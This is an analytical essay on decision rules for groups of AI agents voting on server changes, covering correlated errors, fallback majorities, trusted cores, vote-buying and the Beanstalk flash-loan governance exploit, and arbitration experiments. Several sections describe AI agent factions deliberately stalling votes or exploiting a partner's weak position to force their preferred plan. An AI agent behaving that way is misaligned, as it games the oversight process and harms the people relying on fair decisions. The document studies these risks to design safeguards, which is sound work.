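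More votes from the same models add little. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled five open models up to 25 times each and found no voting method that reliably improved on a single answer. Making the models' answers more random changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Shared facts also don't fully explain why different models agree. When the researchers showed models meaningless strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more often than by chance.

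Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show that this sets a limit on accuracy. In their model, a hidden score determines whether an agent is right. Part of the score is common to all agents, like the difficulty of the question, and the rest is specific to each agent. If α is each agent's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the scores, the error rate of even an infinitely large group can't fall below

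Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With α = 0.65 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 29%. One agent alone is wrong 35% of the time, so even endless extra agents would prevent only about a sixth of its mistakes.

The same model shows what happens to the fallback. At ρ = 0.5, the correlation between two agents' errors is about 0.32, slightly lower than Kohli measured. For ten agents that are each right 65% of the time, the results are:

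| Result | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with at least six votes | 75% | 65% |
| Wrong, with at least six votes | 9% | 27% |
| Five-to-five tie | 15% | 8% |
| Six-to-four majority is right | 78% | 56% |

With correlated errors, a six-to-four majority is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The group also stalls less often, so the fallback has fewer deadlocks to resolve. A wrong decision now has to be only a little over twice as bad as a stall to justify a threshold of seven, compared with about four and a half times as bad when errors are independent.

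These figures depend on the model used to calculate them. He and Yu point out that two groups can have the same average correlation but very different risks of many agents being wrong together. Suppose six of the ten agents share a flaw that makes them all approve a faulty update in 5% of cases. Under the fallback, their six votes are enough for the update to be installed, so the risk is at least 5%, and adding more copies of the same AI model can't reduce it.

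Some evidence favours voting. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), selecting answers by agreement among different models worked better on all seven tests than letting one model judge its own answers. Kohli's results differ partly because they compare voting with the best member of a panel, which is harder to beat than a model judging its own work. The type of question may also matter. Wrong answers to an open-ended problem can differ from each other while right ones match, but in a yes-or-no vote on an update, every wrong vote supports the same option.

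Agents could also abstain when they are likely to be wrong. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) has each agent track how often it was right on earlier tasks and vote only if it is confident enough that its accuracy exceeds 50%. An agent with three right answers and two wrong ones would be about 65% confident of this, so it would vote if the required confidence were 50% but abstain if it were 75%. Karge proves that this approach extends the classical jury theorem, under which a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

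The proof still assumes that agents make independent errors on each task. Abstention removes agents that are often wrong, but not agents that are usually right and occasionally all wrong together. It also makes a fixed threshold harder to reach. If four of the ten agents abstain, the fallback requires all six others to agree. The company could count only the votes cast, but then if seven agents abstained, two confident agents could outvote the third and decide for all ten.

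### Duplicate, owned and borrowed votes

Giving each agent one vote is fair only if the agents are separate. If anyone can add an agent to the group, an attacker can create copies and have them vote, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose four of the ten agents support a faulty update and six oppose it. If the attacker adds three copies that support the update, it passes seven to six. If the company required 70% of the votes, the attacker would need ten copies, for fourteen votes out of twenty.

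A fixed membership prevents such additions, but one owner may still control several of the ten seats. Suppose an attacker's agents always vote for a faulty update, while each other agent approves it by mistake 35% of the time, independently:

| Seats the attacker controls | Faulty update passes with a threshold of seven | Faulty update passes with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 17.2% |
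| 2 | 10.6% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 46.8% |

An attacker with three seats therefore succeeds nearly half the time without bribing anyone. To be certain of success, it needs six votes, which cost £60,000 at the earlier price of £10,000 per agent, compared with £30,000 for three members of a trusted core. The fallback is easier to capture than the strict rule but harder to capture than the core.

Votes are especially easy to obtain when people can trade them. Many blockchain projects are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote through software, usually with one vote per token. In April 2022, an attacker used borrowed votes to rob Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value.

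Beanstalk had an emergency procedure for urgent changes. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), a proposal could take effect after 24 hours if it had about two-thirds of the voting power. New tokens could vote at once. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker waited until the 24 hours had passed.
2. It took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, a loan that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction.
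3. With this money, it acquired about 80% of the voting power.
4. It voted for its own proposal, which passed immediately and sent Beanstalk's funds to the attacker.
5. It repaid the loan and kept the rest.

Everything from the loan onwards happened in one transaction. Fortune (2022) reported an estimated loss of $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $80 million. Beanstalk put the theft of assets other than its own tokens at roughly $76 million. Its project leads, quoted in The Paypers, blamed the lack of a "flash loan resistant measure" of voting power.

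Unlike the server company's fallback, Beanstalk's procedure required a supermajority and could be used without an earlier vote failing. The supermajority requirement makes the case more worrying, because even a high threshold didn't stop an attacker who could borrow enough votes for a few seconds. The waiting period didn't help either, since the attacker didn't need any votes until it was over.

A majority can also take control with votes it owns. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on DAOs, notes that holders of a simple majority of tokens can generally pass any proposal, including one that gives them the organisation's money. This is most tempting when the money is worth more than the tokens needed to take it. *SoK* doesn't count it as an attack to dissolve a DAO and pay all token holders in proportion to their votes.

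### Minorities that always lose

A majority can dominate without cheating. Suppose six of the ten server agents work for the payments department and four for customer support, and they vote on which servers to shut down for maintenance during busy hours. If a decision needs seven votes, the payments agents need at least one support agent, so they have a reason to compromise. If a deadlock falls back to a majority vote, they can choose the support servers every time.

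How unfair this is depends on the question. If all ten agents only want to know whether an update is safe, outvoted agents still benefit when the majority is right. When interests conflict, the same agents may be worse off after every decision. May's theorem does not rule this out, because a rule can treat all votes equally while the same four voters lose every time.

In *Majoritarianism and Monoculture (M&M)*, Ahmed, Toliver and Nakib (2025) argue that computer scientists built this problem into many systems by treating disagreement as a sign of attack. They cite DigixDAO, which a majority voted to dissolve in 2020. They say the sizeable minority that objected or was offline received no compensation.

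Software shared by many members can create a majority that nobody intended. When Ahmed and colleagues wrote their paper, one program ran on 83.7% of the computers that process Ethereum's transactions. Anyone who compromised that program would control a majority, no matter how many people owned the computers. The server group has the same weakness if six of its agents run on one model.

### Do the safeguards work?

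Identity checks can help prevent duplicate agents. If the company gives each verified owner a fixed number of votes, the checks can also stop a borrower from turning money directly into votes. But a verified owner can still sell their vote, and one person can register agents through several companies.

Capping the number of agents per owner limits the damage if the company knows who owns each agent. With a cap of two, it takes at least three owners to reach six votes and four to reach seven. With a cap of three, it takes at least two owners to reach six votes and three to reach seven.

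Caps per model are less effective than they look. *SynthAVE* measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. By Kohli's formula, ten agents from one family would be worth 1.7 independent votes, and ten from different families only 2.5. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing voters for diversity, arguing that a simple majority is insufficient when failures correlate. He and Yu would count diversity only if tests show that it reduces joint mistakes.

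Turkmen and colleagues suggest a more precise method: add the model that contributes the most information beyond what the others provide. On three collections of questions and film reviews, this method outperformed taking the most accurate models. But it requires past cases with known answers, which the server company may not have for rare or new kinds of update. A cap also depends on honest reporting, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that members may lie about which software they run.

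Secret simultaneous votes stop agents from copying each other. To keep a public record as well, the company can have each agent post a sealed vote that it can't change, then open it once all ten are in. An agent that refuses to open its vote would count as absent. A vote buyer could still check the opened votes, so this method does little against bribery.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent shared mistakes. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) tested groups on a well-known logic puzzle. Hiding the other agents' answers destroyed agreement among models in ordinary chat mode but barely reduced it among models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem before answering. Those models may have remembered the puzzle's solution. On a reworded version with the same logic, they still mostly agreed, but most of the answers they agreed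 on were wrong.

Delays help if they come at the right point. The server company can fix the list of voters before anyone makes a proposal, so that an attacker can't add or rent agents at the last minute. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* recommends giving votes more weight the longer someone has held them. In a simple version with a 30-day period, tokens held for one day would count for one-thirtieth of their normal weight, and tokens borrowed through a flash loan would count for almost nothing.

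A second delay, between the vote and its effect, has the same benefits and drawbacks as it does for a trusted core. Ahmed and colleagues suggest letting a large minority delay or veto a decision, since strong disagreement may be a sign that an attacker has compromised the majority. In the server group, letting four agents veto a decision would restore the original deadlock, but letting them delay it once, for one day, would not.

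Protected rights are the best safeguard for a lasting minority because they limit what the majority can decide. Ahmed and colleagues point to company law in England and Wales, where shareholders with about a quarter of the shares can block some major resolutions. The server company could likewise keep the threshold at seven, with no fallback, for deleting data or changing the voting rules. It could also limit how often one department's servers go offline.

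These protections bring back deadlock for the decisions they cover, which is acceptable only if the default outcome is safe. The company must also define the protected matters before a dispute begins. If six agents could decide by fallback majority whether a proposal affects a protected right, they could remove the protection whenever it blocked a proposal they supported.

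## Does having a fallback encourage agents to stall?

A fallback can change how agents vote even if the group never uses it. Agents that look ahead can compare a proposal with what they expect to get if the vote fails, and refuse anything worse. A faction that expects to win under the fallback therefore has a reason to refuse a compromise and wait. The stall rates calculated so far don't include this effect, because they are based on the assumption that agents vote for what they think is right, whatever happens next.

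### The default outcome as a bargaining weapon

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the standard model of this comparison. In its votes on public spending, one body, the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level the law has already fixed. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what each voter wants, so it proposes the largest budget that enough voters still prefer to the default.

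Suppose the ten server agents must decide how many hours a week to spend on security scans. One agent prefers one hour, another two, and so on up to ten. Only the agent that prefers ten hours may make a proposal. Each agent votes for either the proposal or the default, whichever is closer to its own preference, and accepts the proposal if the two are equally close.

With a threshold of seven, the proposal needs the votes of the agents that prefer four hours or more, and the agent that prefers four is the hardest to win over. If the default is d hours, that agent accepts a longer time x as long as x − 4 ≤ 4 − d, or x ≤ 8 − d. With a threshold of six, the hardest to win over is the agent that prefers five hours, and the limit becomes 10 − d.

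| Default (hours) | Most that can pass with seven votes | Most that can pass with six votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | No increase | 6 |

The worse the default is for the other agents, the more the proposer can get. With no scans as the default, seven agents vote for eight hours, although seven of the ten would prefer fewer. If the company guaranteed three hours as the default, the proposer could get only five, which six of the ten agents prefer to eight. Romer and Rosenthal reached the same paradoxical conclusion that a large majority of voters may be better off if the proposer can impose some tax without their vote.

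They suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon. Districts there needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal base, which grew by 6% a year from a figure set in 1916. The model predicts higher spending in districts with a low base, because rejecting the budget would leave their schools with little or no money.

The model allows only one proposal. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the setter makes a series of proposals, each adapted to whatever passed before. If the set of options is rich enough, as when a group divides a sum of money, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This doesn't apply to the scanning hours, where the setter can't raise a default of four hours with seven votes, however often it tries. For more complex questions, though, choosing a fair default may protect the agents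 less than letting all of them make proposals.

### When refusing a compromise pays

Suppose all ten agents want to install an update. Six want to update every server at once and four want to do it gradually. Both sides would accept a compromise that tests the update on a spare machine first. Each agent values its own side's plan at 10, the compromise at 7, the other side's plan at 2 and no update at 0. The delay from a stall lowers the outcome's value by 1 for every agent.

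Without a fallback, neither side can pass its plan while the other resists, so the compromise is the best either can expect. With a fallback to majority rule, the six can reject the compromise, wait for the vote to fail, and then pass their own plan, which gives them 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 7.

More generally, let W be the value of winning under the fallback, L the value of losing, K the value of the compromise and c the cost of a stall. An agent that thinks its side will win with probability p does better by refusing the compromise if

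pW + (1 − p)L − c > K, or p > (K + c − L) / (W − L).

Here that means p > (7 + 1 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75%. The next table shows what each side can expect after a stall if agents keep their positions:

| Fallback | Each of the six expects | Each of the four expects |
|---|---|---|
| None, so no update | −1 | −1 |
| Majority of six | 9 | 1 |
| Fixed core with three members from the six | 9 | 1 |
| Core of four drawn by lot from the ten | 3.8 | 1.1 |

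The figure for a random core is low because the core often ties. Of the 210 possible cores, 95 would back the six, 25 would back the four and 90 would split evenly, as calculated earlier. A tie leaves the servers without the update. Both sides therefore prefer the compromise to a randomly drawn core.

With a fallback to majority vote, the six may never have to carry out their threat. If the four see that they will lose, they can expect 1 after a stall but 2 if they accept the other plan immediately. If they accept, the records would show a unanimous vote and no deadlock, so a company that counts only deadlocks would miss that the four lost their compromise because of the fallback.

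A stall is more likely when both sides expect to win. Suppose the core is made up of neutral outsiders who are equally likely to back either plan. Each side's true expected payoff from escalating is 5, so both should compromise. But if each side overestimates its chance of winning at 80%, each expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4, and both refuse.

### How many agents can force a decision?

A smallest winning coalition is the smallest group that can get its proposal adopted. The figures below assume that all other agents resist, meaning they vote against the coalition and try to settle the matter their own way first. As before, N is the group's size and q is its normal threshold. The fallback majority is m, and the number of core votes needed is r.

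| Rule | Smallest winning coalition | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 7 | q |
| Fallback majority | 6 | max(m, N − q + 1) |
| Fixed core drawn from the group | 4, including 3 core members | max(r, N − q + 1) |
| Core members may call in a matter without a stall | 3 core members | r |

A coalition needs at least a blocking minority, N − q + 1 = 4 agents, to keep the others from deciding before the fallback begins. Six agents are enough, so if the fallback is a majority vote, the same six can cause the stall and then win the vote.

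With a fixed core, three members can win the final decision but can't cause the stall alone, because the other seven agents could vote to leave the servers as they are and close the question. They can cause it if any fourth agent joins them. Only 25 of the 210 possible groups of four include at least three core members, so the core gives a few particular agents much more power while the rest gain little. If core members can escalate a matter to the core whenever they like, the three don't need a fourth agent.

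Two changes make the core harder to exploit. If six agents must declare a deadlock, as considered earlier, a coalition needs six members whichever fallback the company uses. If the core consists entirely of outsiders, a coalition needs four agents to cause the stall and three core members to win. That total of seven is the same as with no fallback, although bribery or a shared owner could still make three core members easier to control than three ordinary agents.

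The assumption that everyone else resists makes these numbers high. Some agents may support a bad proposal by mistake. A party that can duplicate or borrow votes, as in the Beanstalk attack, also needs fewer genuine allies.

### The chilling effect of arbitration

The best evidence on how people respond to a known fallback comes from wage negotiations. If a union and an employer can't agree, the fallback may be a strike or a settlement imposed by an outside arbitrator. Arbitration avoids the cost of a strike, much as escalation to a trusted core avoids a lasting stall.

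Critics say arbitration has a chilling effect, meaning it discourages concessions. Suppose a union asks for an 8% raise, the employer offers 2%, and the arbitrator splits the difference at 5%. If the union had already come down to 6%, the arbitrator would have awarded 4%, so a side that expects the arbitrator to split the difference has a reason to concede nothing.

Field studies find more disputes where arbitration is available. *Alternative dispute resolution* (Dickinson, 2014) cites Canadian public-sector contracts, where disputes were more common under compulsory arbitration than where workers had the right to strike. The comparison is difficult because the laws were hard to classify. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) reports that critics of one Canadian study argued that it had misclassified over 30% of its negotiations, although its main results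 still held after their corrections.

The explanation is less certain than the finding. Bolton and Katok point to substantial evidence that arbitrators don't simply split the difference. When an award falls halfway between two offers, it may be because both sides guessed what the arbitrator would consider fair and placed their offers on either side of it.

### Final-offer arbitration

In 1966, Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them without changing it. An extreme offer is risky because the arbitrator will probably pick the other one. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical bills since 2022. The server company would have a similar system if its core had to choose between the agents' two plans.

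In theory, the two offers still don't meet. Suppose both sides know that the arbitrator's idea of a fair number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and that the arbitrator picks the closer offer. With offers placed evenly around the middle, each side wins half the time. If one side asks for one unit more, it gains one unit in half of all cases. But the midpoint between the offers also moves by half a unit, which lowers that side's chance of winning by half the height of the curve at its centre, h. Each lost case costs it the whole gap g between the offers. The gain and the loss balance when

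½ = ½ × h × g, so g = 1/h = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ.

Greater uncertainty about the arbitrator therefore pushes the offers further apart. With an expected award of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, the two sides would offer about 425 and 575.

### What the experiments found

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; journal version 1992) compared several fallbacks in a laboratory study that became a model for later ones. Pairs of people bargained over how to divide a sum of money and could revise their demands until they agreed or ran out of time. For some pairs, a computer arbitrated if they failed to agree. It drew a notional fair award from a fixed distribution, which was the same for conventional and final-offer arbitration. Other pairs had no arbitrator and lost the whole sum if they disagreed.

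Disputes were much rarer when disagreement meant losing everything. The dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was at least as high as under comparable conventional arbitration. A later paper puts the difference at 10 percentage points.

The computer ignored the bargainers' offers when it drew a fair award, so under conventional arbitration nobody could gain by taking an extreme position and hoping the arbitrator would split the difference. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objects that this design rules out the original chilling effect. The criticism is fair, but the same feature makes the result more relevant to the server group, because disputes rose even though stubbornness couldn't influence the arbitrator. Making a failure to agree less harmful to the bargainers may therefore be enough to cause more disputes.

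Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, noted that the earlier study had shown people past fair awards under conventional arbitration but past pairs of offers under final-offer arbitration, which may have given them different ideas of the risk. He instead gave everyone the same list of 100 past draws. Each of 48 pairs then bargained for 20 rounds, five without arbitration and five under each of three forms of it. Every form of arbitration still led to more disputes than none at all. Conventional arbitration led to the fewest disputes of the three, although its advantage over final-offer arbitration was statistically significant in only some of his analyses.

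Dickinson attributes this to optimism. In related experiments, he asked people what number the arbitrator would consider fair when the true average was 500. Those who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524, although both groups had seen the same kind of data.

Bolton and Katok tested whether arbitration also keeps people from learning to agree. In each condition, 25 fixed pairs bargained over 100 chips for 12 rounds. Without arbitration, both people got nothing if they failed to agree. With arbitration, a dispute gave each person 45 chips on average and never more than 50, so an equal split was always better than arbitration. Pairs learned to avoid disputes in both conditions, but more slowly with arbitration. If the server agents remember earlier votes, a fallback could similarly slow their progress towards plans that both sides accept.

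Other experiments show that details of the procedure matter. Kritikos used human arbitrators and found that final-offer arbitration caused far fewer disputes than conventional arbitration. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, gave one side private information about the case and varied when the two sides submitted their final offers:

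| Experiment | No arbitration | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kritikos | About 10% disputes | About 33% | Slightly more than with no arbitration |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, offers submitted after talks | Not tested | 41% | 56% |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, offers submitted before talks | Not tested | 41% | 37% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between 41% and 37%, but not the one between 56% and 37%. When people submitted their offers first, they could see what the arbitrator would have to choose from and still had time to settle. The server company could likewise make both sides submit their final plans to the core and then give the group one more vote.

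*Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising* (Deck, Farmer and Zeng, 2004) tested a more complicated rule that did better still. The side whose offer is closer to the arbitrator's figure wins, and the size of the award depends on how far the loser's offer was from that figure. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and the arbitrator favours an equal split. One asks for $55 and the other for $80. The first person wins and gets $50 + $30 = $80, because the loser asked for $30 too much. This rule penalises extreme demands, and 93% of pairs settled before arbitration, compared with 75% under the ordinary final-offer rule. The rule requires a quantity that the arbitrator can adjust, so agents could use it to set the number of scanning hours but not to decide whether to install an update.

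### When a bad fallback helps

The same experiments support the opposite strategy of making the fallback unattractive. Ashenfelter and colleagues found fewer disputes when disagreement cost more and when awards under conventional arbitration varied more. Most people dislike risk, so an unpredictable arbitrator can make a guaranteed compromise look better.

But fewer disputes don't necessarily mean smaller losses. In Kritikos's experiment, about 10% of negotiations without arbitration ended with nothing for either side, so disputes destroyed about 10% of the money at stake. With conventional arbitration, a third ended in dispute, but the arbitrator still divided the money. If each arbitration had cost less than 30% of that money, arbitration would have reduced the total loss from disputes. Deck and colleagues cite estimates of dispute costs from 9% to 80%, so either system could be cheaper.

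The server company can make the same comparison. If a failed vote leaves a security hole open, a few failures may do more harm than many escalations to a core that decides within an hour.

Uncertainty can also discourage settlement, because a wider range of possible awards leaves more room for wishful thinking. In his 2014 review, Dickinson concludes from laboratory experiments that optimism prevents settlements more than people's attitude to risk promotes them.

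### Do language-model agents stall on purpose?

Several recent experiments let language-model agents bargain, but they don't appear to test whether agents block a vote to reach a fallback they prefer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing negotiating agents, comes closest in one respect, because it defines what happens if there is no agreement and includes negotiations in which no deal would benefit both sides. Walking away from such a negotiation is the right choice, so the number of deals alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance.

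*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has agents bargain over supply contracts and compares their behaviour with a mathematical solution of the game. It varies how patient the agents are, who makes the first offer and whether demand is high or low. Patience matters for stalling too, since an agent that doesn't mind waiting loses little by letting a vote fail. The paper cautions that its results on how agents divide the gains reflect the prompts they received, not necessarily a built-in tendency.

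There are signs that agents can exploit a partner's weak position. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concerns hold-up, in which one party invests and the other then uses its bargaining power to take much of the benefit. Its title indicates that a contract the agents could renegotiate did not prevent this. The six server agents would use similar leverage if they rejected a compromise because the four had no better alternative. But agents told to maximise profit may behave very differently from agents told to keep servers safe.

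An older comparison, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn about as much as people, while purpose-built statistical agents earned the most. It warns that agents can earn similar amounts using different strategies, and that those that concede too readily are easier to exploit. The agreeable agents in the earlier voting experiments might therefore be more likely to give in to a stall than to start one.

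A simple, direct test would be to give identical groups of ten agents the same disputed plans, tell only some of the groups about the fallback, and count how often each group accepts a compromise. Experimenters should also record which plan passes, because a faction can benefit from the fallback without causing a stall.

### Making stalls less attractive

Of the remedies, charging for escalation has the most direct experimental support, but only a large charge will deter a faction that is sure of winning. In the example, the six agents gain 3 by getting their own plan instead of the compromise, so each must lose more than 3 by stalling. The same delay would also hurt the four, making them even readier to give in. Charging only the losing side would make matters worse, because the six expect to win. Software agents also have no money of their own, so a charge affects them only if their instructions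 or training make them try to avoid it.

Choosing the core at random after a stall makes the result uncertain for everyone. In the example, this discourages stalling because both sides expect to do better with the compromise than with the draw, provided they estimate their chances correctly. The company could calculate the odds and show them to the agents before they vote.

It could also ask the core for a non-binding opinion first. Dickinson reports that such recommendations reduced disputes in experiments, even when the final arbitrator ignored them completely. They probably corrected unrealistic hopes and gave both sides an obvious point to settle on. Recommendations worked less well when they moderately influenced the final award than when the arbitrator mostly adopted or mostly ignored them.

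Limits on repeated objections are easier to evade. Suppose blocking a proposal takes four agents, and each agent may help block two proposals a month. Four agents can then cause two stalls, but six can cause three by taking turns, so the limit favours the larger faction. The company would also have to count missing votes as objections, which could penalise an agent that has crashed. A strict limit could also silence an agent that keeps finding real faults, though returning its objection whenever a test confirms the fault would reduce that danger.

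A fallback that neither side prefers removes the reason to stall, as long as both sides believe the company will use it. The company could leave all the servers without the update, but if the update is urgent, the agents may expect an engineer to step in and choose a plan. It is safer to make the compromise the fallback. If every stall led to the spare-machine test, each agent would get 7 − 1 = 6 by stalling and 7 by agreeing now, so neither would gain from waiting. The same approach works for the scanning hours, where the proposer cannot pass any increase under either threshold if the default is five. The company must choose the moderate plan before it knows what each agent will want, which is much easier for routine updates than for a kind of decision the group has never faced.

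## Which remedy suits which decision, and can they be combined?

If the server company can find a core whose members are skilled, independent and honest, sending stalled votes to it gives better results than a fallback majority. If any of those qualities is missing, the majority may be the better choice. The table compares the designs for ten agents that are each right 65% of the time:

| What happens after a failed vote | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
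|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 51.4% | 2.6% | 46.0% |
| Fallback majority of six | 75.1% | 9.5% | 15.4% |
| Core of four, each member 85% accurate | 92.4% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Core of four, each member 65% accurate | 77.3% | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Captured core | 51.4% | 48.6% | 0% |

These figures assume that all errors are independent, that every agent votes, and that each votes for what it believes is right. They also assume that the core has four new members, three of whom must agree, and that stalled cases are no harder for them than other cases. In the last row, an attacker controls the core and always picks the wrong option, so the core wrongly decides every stalled case, or 46.0% of all cases.

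A core that is no more accurate than the group does only slightly better than a majority vote and is a much easier target. The core with 85% accuracy makes fewer wrong decisions than the majority only if the chance that someone has captured it is below about 14%. For the core with 65% accuracy, the limit is about 3%. The majority's figures are also unreliable, because majorities are wrong far more often when agents share mistakes, as the earlier calculation with correlated errors showed.

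### How bad is a mistake compared with a stall?

The company can use the same figures to decide whether a remedy is worth having at all. Let W be the cost of a wrong decision and S the cost of leaving a case undecided. A remedy that settles a share d of the stalled cases, and gets a share e of them wrong, saves money if

e × W < d × S, or W / S < d / e.

| Remedy | Stalled cases it settles (d) | Stalled cases it gets wrong (e) | Worth using if a mistake costs less than |
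|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback majority | 66.6% | 15.0% | 4.4 stalls |
| Core, 65% accurate | 68.9% | 12.6% | 5.5 stalls |
| Core, 85% accurate | 90.2% | 1.2% | 75 stalls |
| Core, 85% accurate, with a 5% chance of capture | 90.7% | 6.1% | 15 stalls |

When a mistake is more than 75 times as bad as a stall, even the good core does more harm than good, and the company should accept the default outcome. A 5% risk of capture (last row) hardly changes how many cases the core settles, but it lowers this limit from 75 to 15.

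### Four kinds of decision

The ratio depends on how harmful a delay would be and whether the company can undo an error. The ratio makes sense only if the decision has a correct answer.

| Decision | Cost of delay | Can the company undo an error? | Is there a correct answer? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a server that may be leaking data | High, within minutes | Yes | Yes, but there is no time to find it | A few core members may act at once |
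| Delete old customer records for good | Usually low | No | Often | No fallback, and the core must also agree |
| Work out which fault caused an outage | Moderate | Usually | Yes | An independent, expert core |
| Divide server time between two owners | Moderate | Partly, in the next period | No | A neutral core and a fair default |

For the suspected leak, a rule that starts with a failed vote is too slow. The company could let any two of the four core members disconnect the server immediately. If each is right 85% of the time, a necessary disconnection happens 98.8% of the time, compared with 89.0% if three must agree. But false alarms also rise, from 1.2% to 11.0% of cases where nothing is wrong. The two-member rule is a good choice if reconnecting takes five minutes, but a bad one if the server handles payments on the busiest day of the year, because the company can't recover the lost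 sales.

The deletion calls for the opposite approach. If the company ought to keep the records, seven or more agents will still vote to delete them 2.6% of the time. Also requiring approval from three core members reduces that risk to 0.03%, if the core's errors are independent and its members are 85% accurate. However, when deletion is right, both bodies will approve it only 45.8% of the time. The company can accept that if storage is cheap, but not if the law requires it to delete the records by a deadline.

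A core's expertise matters most for questions such as what caused an outage. The company should give the core new evidence, such as the server logs, and check the core's accuracy on past cases that divided the group. It should also allow the answer "unknown", because if the procedure forces a choice between two causes, engineers may treat a guess as an established fact and stop looking for the real fault.

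When two owners compete for server time, accuracy doesn't help the company choose a remedy. If one owner has six of the ten agents, a fallback to majority vote lets it win every dispute. A core can be fairer if each owner appoints one member and both approve the other two. Since three of the four must agree, neither owner's appointee can win or block a decision alone. The company also needs a default that neither side would stall to obtain, such as dividing the hours in proportion to each owner's past use.

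### Which remedy should come first?

The company can use both remedies in sequence. If the core goes first and splits two to two, the original majority of six can settle the case. If the majority goes first, the core decides only after a five-to-five tie. With core members who are 85% accurate, the results are:

| After a failed vote | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Cases that reach the core | Wrong if the core is captured |
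|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 92.4% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Core, then majority | 94.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Majority, then core | 88.8% | 9.7% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 24.9% |

Decisions are more accurate when the core goes first, but putting the majority first sends the core about a third as many cases, which saves reviewers' time and halves the damage an attacker could do. If the core's members are only 65% accurate, the process is right in 84.7% of cases when the core goes first and 83.8% when the majority does. With so small a difference, the company may as well put the majority first and give the core less power.

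### Letting the core pause or delay

A core can act quickly without making the final decision. In the suspected leak, two core members disconnect the server, and the ten agents vote the next day on whether it stays offline. Arbitrum's council similarly froze stolen money and left the decision to release it to a later vote.

The company must decide in advance what happens if the later vote is tied. It could require six votes to keep the server offline or six votes to reconnect it:

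| Rule for the later vote | Necessary disconnection survives | Needless disconnection survives |
|---|---|---|
| Six votes to keep the server offline | 74.2% | 1.0% |
| Six votes to reconnect it | 89.4% | 2.7% |

The percentages combine the core's first decision with the group's vote, and they differ only because of five-to-five ties. Requiring six votes to reconnect is better for a serious leak, but it lets the core and five agents keep a server offline indefinitely. The company could add an expiry date to the pause. It should also prevent the core from repeating the same pause as soon as it expires, unless new evidence has appeared.

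In the reverse arrangement, the majority decides and the core can only delay its decision. Since 1949, for example, Britain's House of Lords has been able to delay most bills for about a year but not to stop them.

A delay is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. Suppose the fallback majority would approve a faulty update 9.5% of the time. The core spots the problem in 89.0% of those cases and delays the update for a day, during which a test on a spare machine finds 80% of faults. If the company drops any update that fails the test, the risk falls from 9.5% to 2.7%. Without a test or new arguments, the same six agents would probably approve the update a day later.

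This combination limits what an attacker can gain by capturing the core. A captured core can't install anything, and if it may delay each proposal only once, it can keep a security hole open for one extra day. But the core can't stop a determined majority, so this design isn't enough protection for deleting records.

### When the core stalls: Uniting for Peace

The United Nations has long had a procedure for passing a question from a deadlocked core to a wider body. Its Security Council has 15 members and primary responsibility for international peace. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and each can veto any substantive decision. In November 1950, when disagreements over the Korean War had paralysed the Council, the General Assembly of all member states adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace. Security Council Report's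 *Living with the Veto* (2026) and United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) describe how it works:

1. A veto, or by most accounts the threat of one, keeps the Council from responding to a threat to peace or an act of aggression.
2. Nine members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, call an emergency special session of the Assembly.
3. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours.
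4. It can recommend joint action, including armed force in some cases, if two-thirds of those voting agree.

The second step is well designed because a request from the Council counts as a procedural matter, which can't be vetoed, so the state that caused the deadlock can't also prevent the referral. The server company should likewise ensure that if two core members can block a decision, they can't also keep the case from going back to the group.

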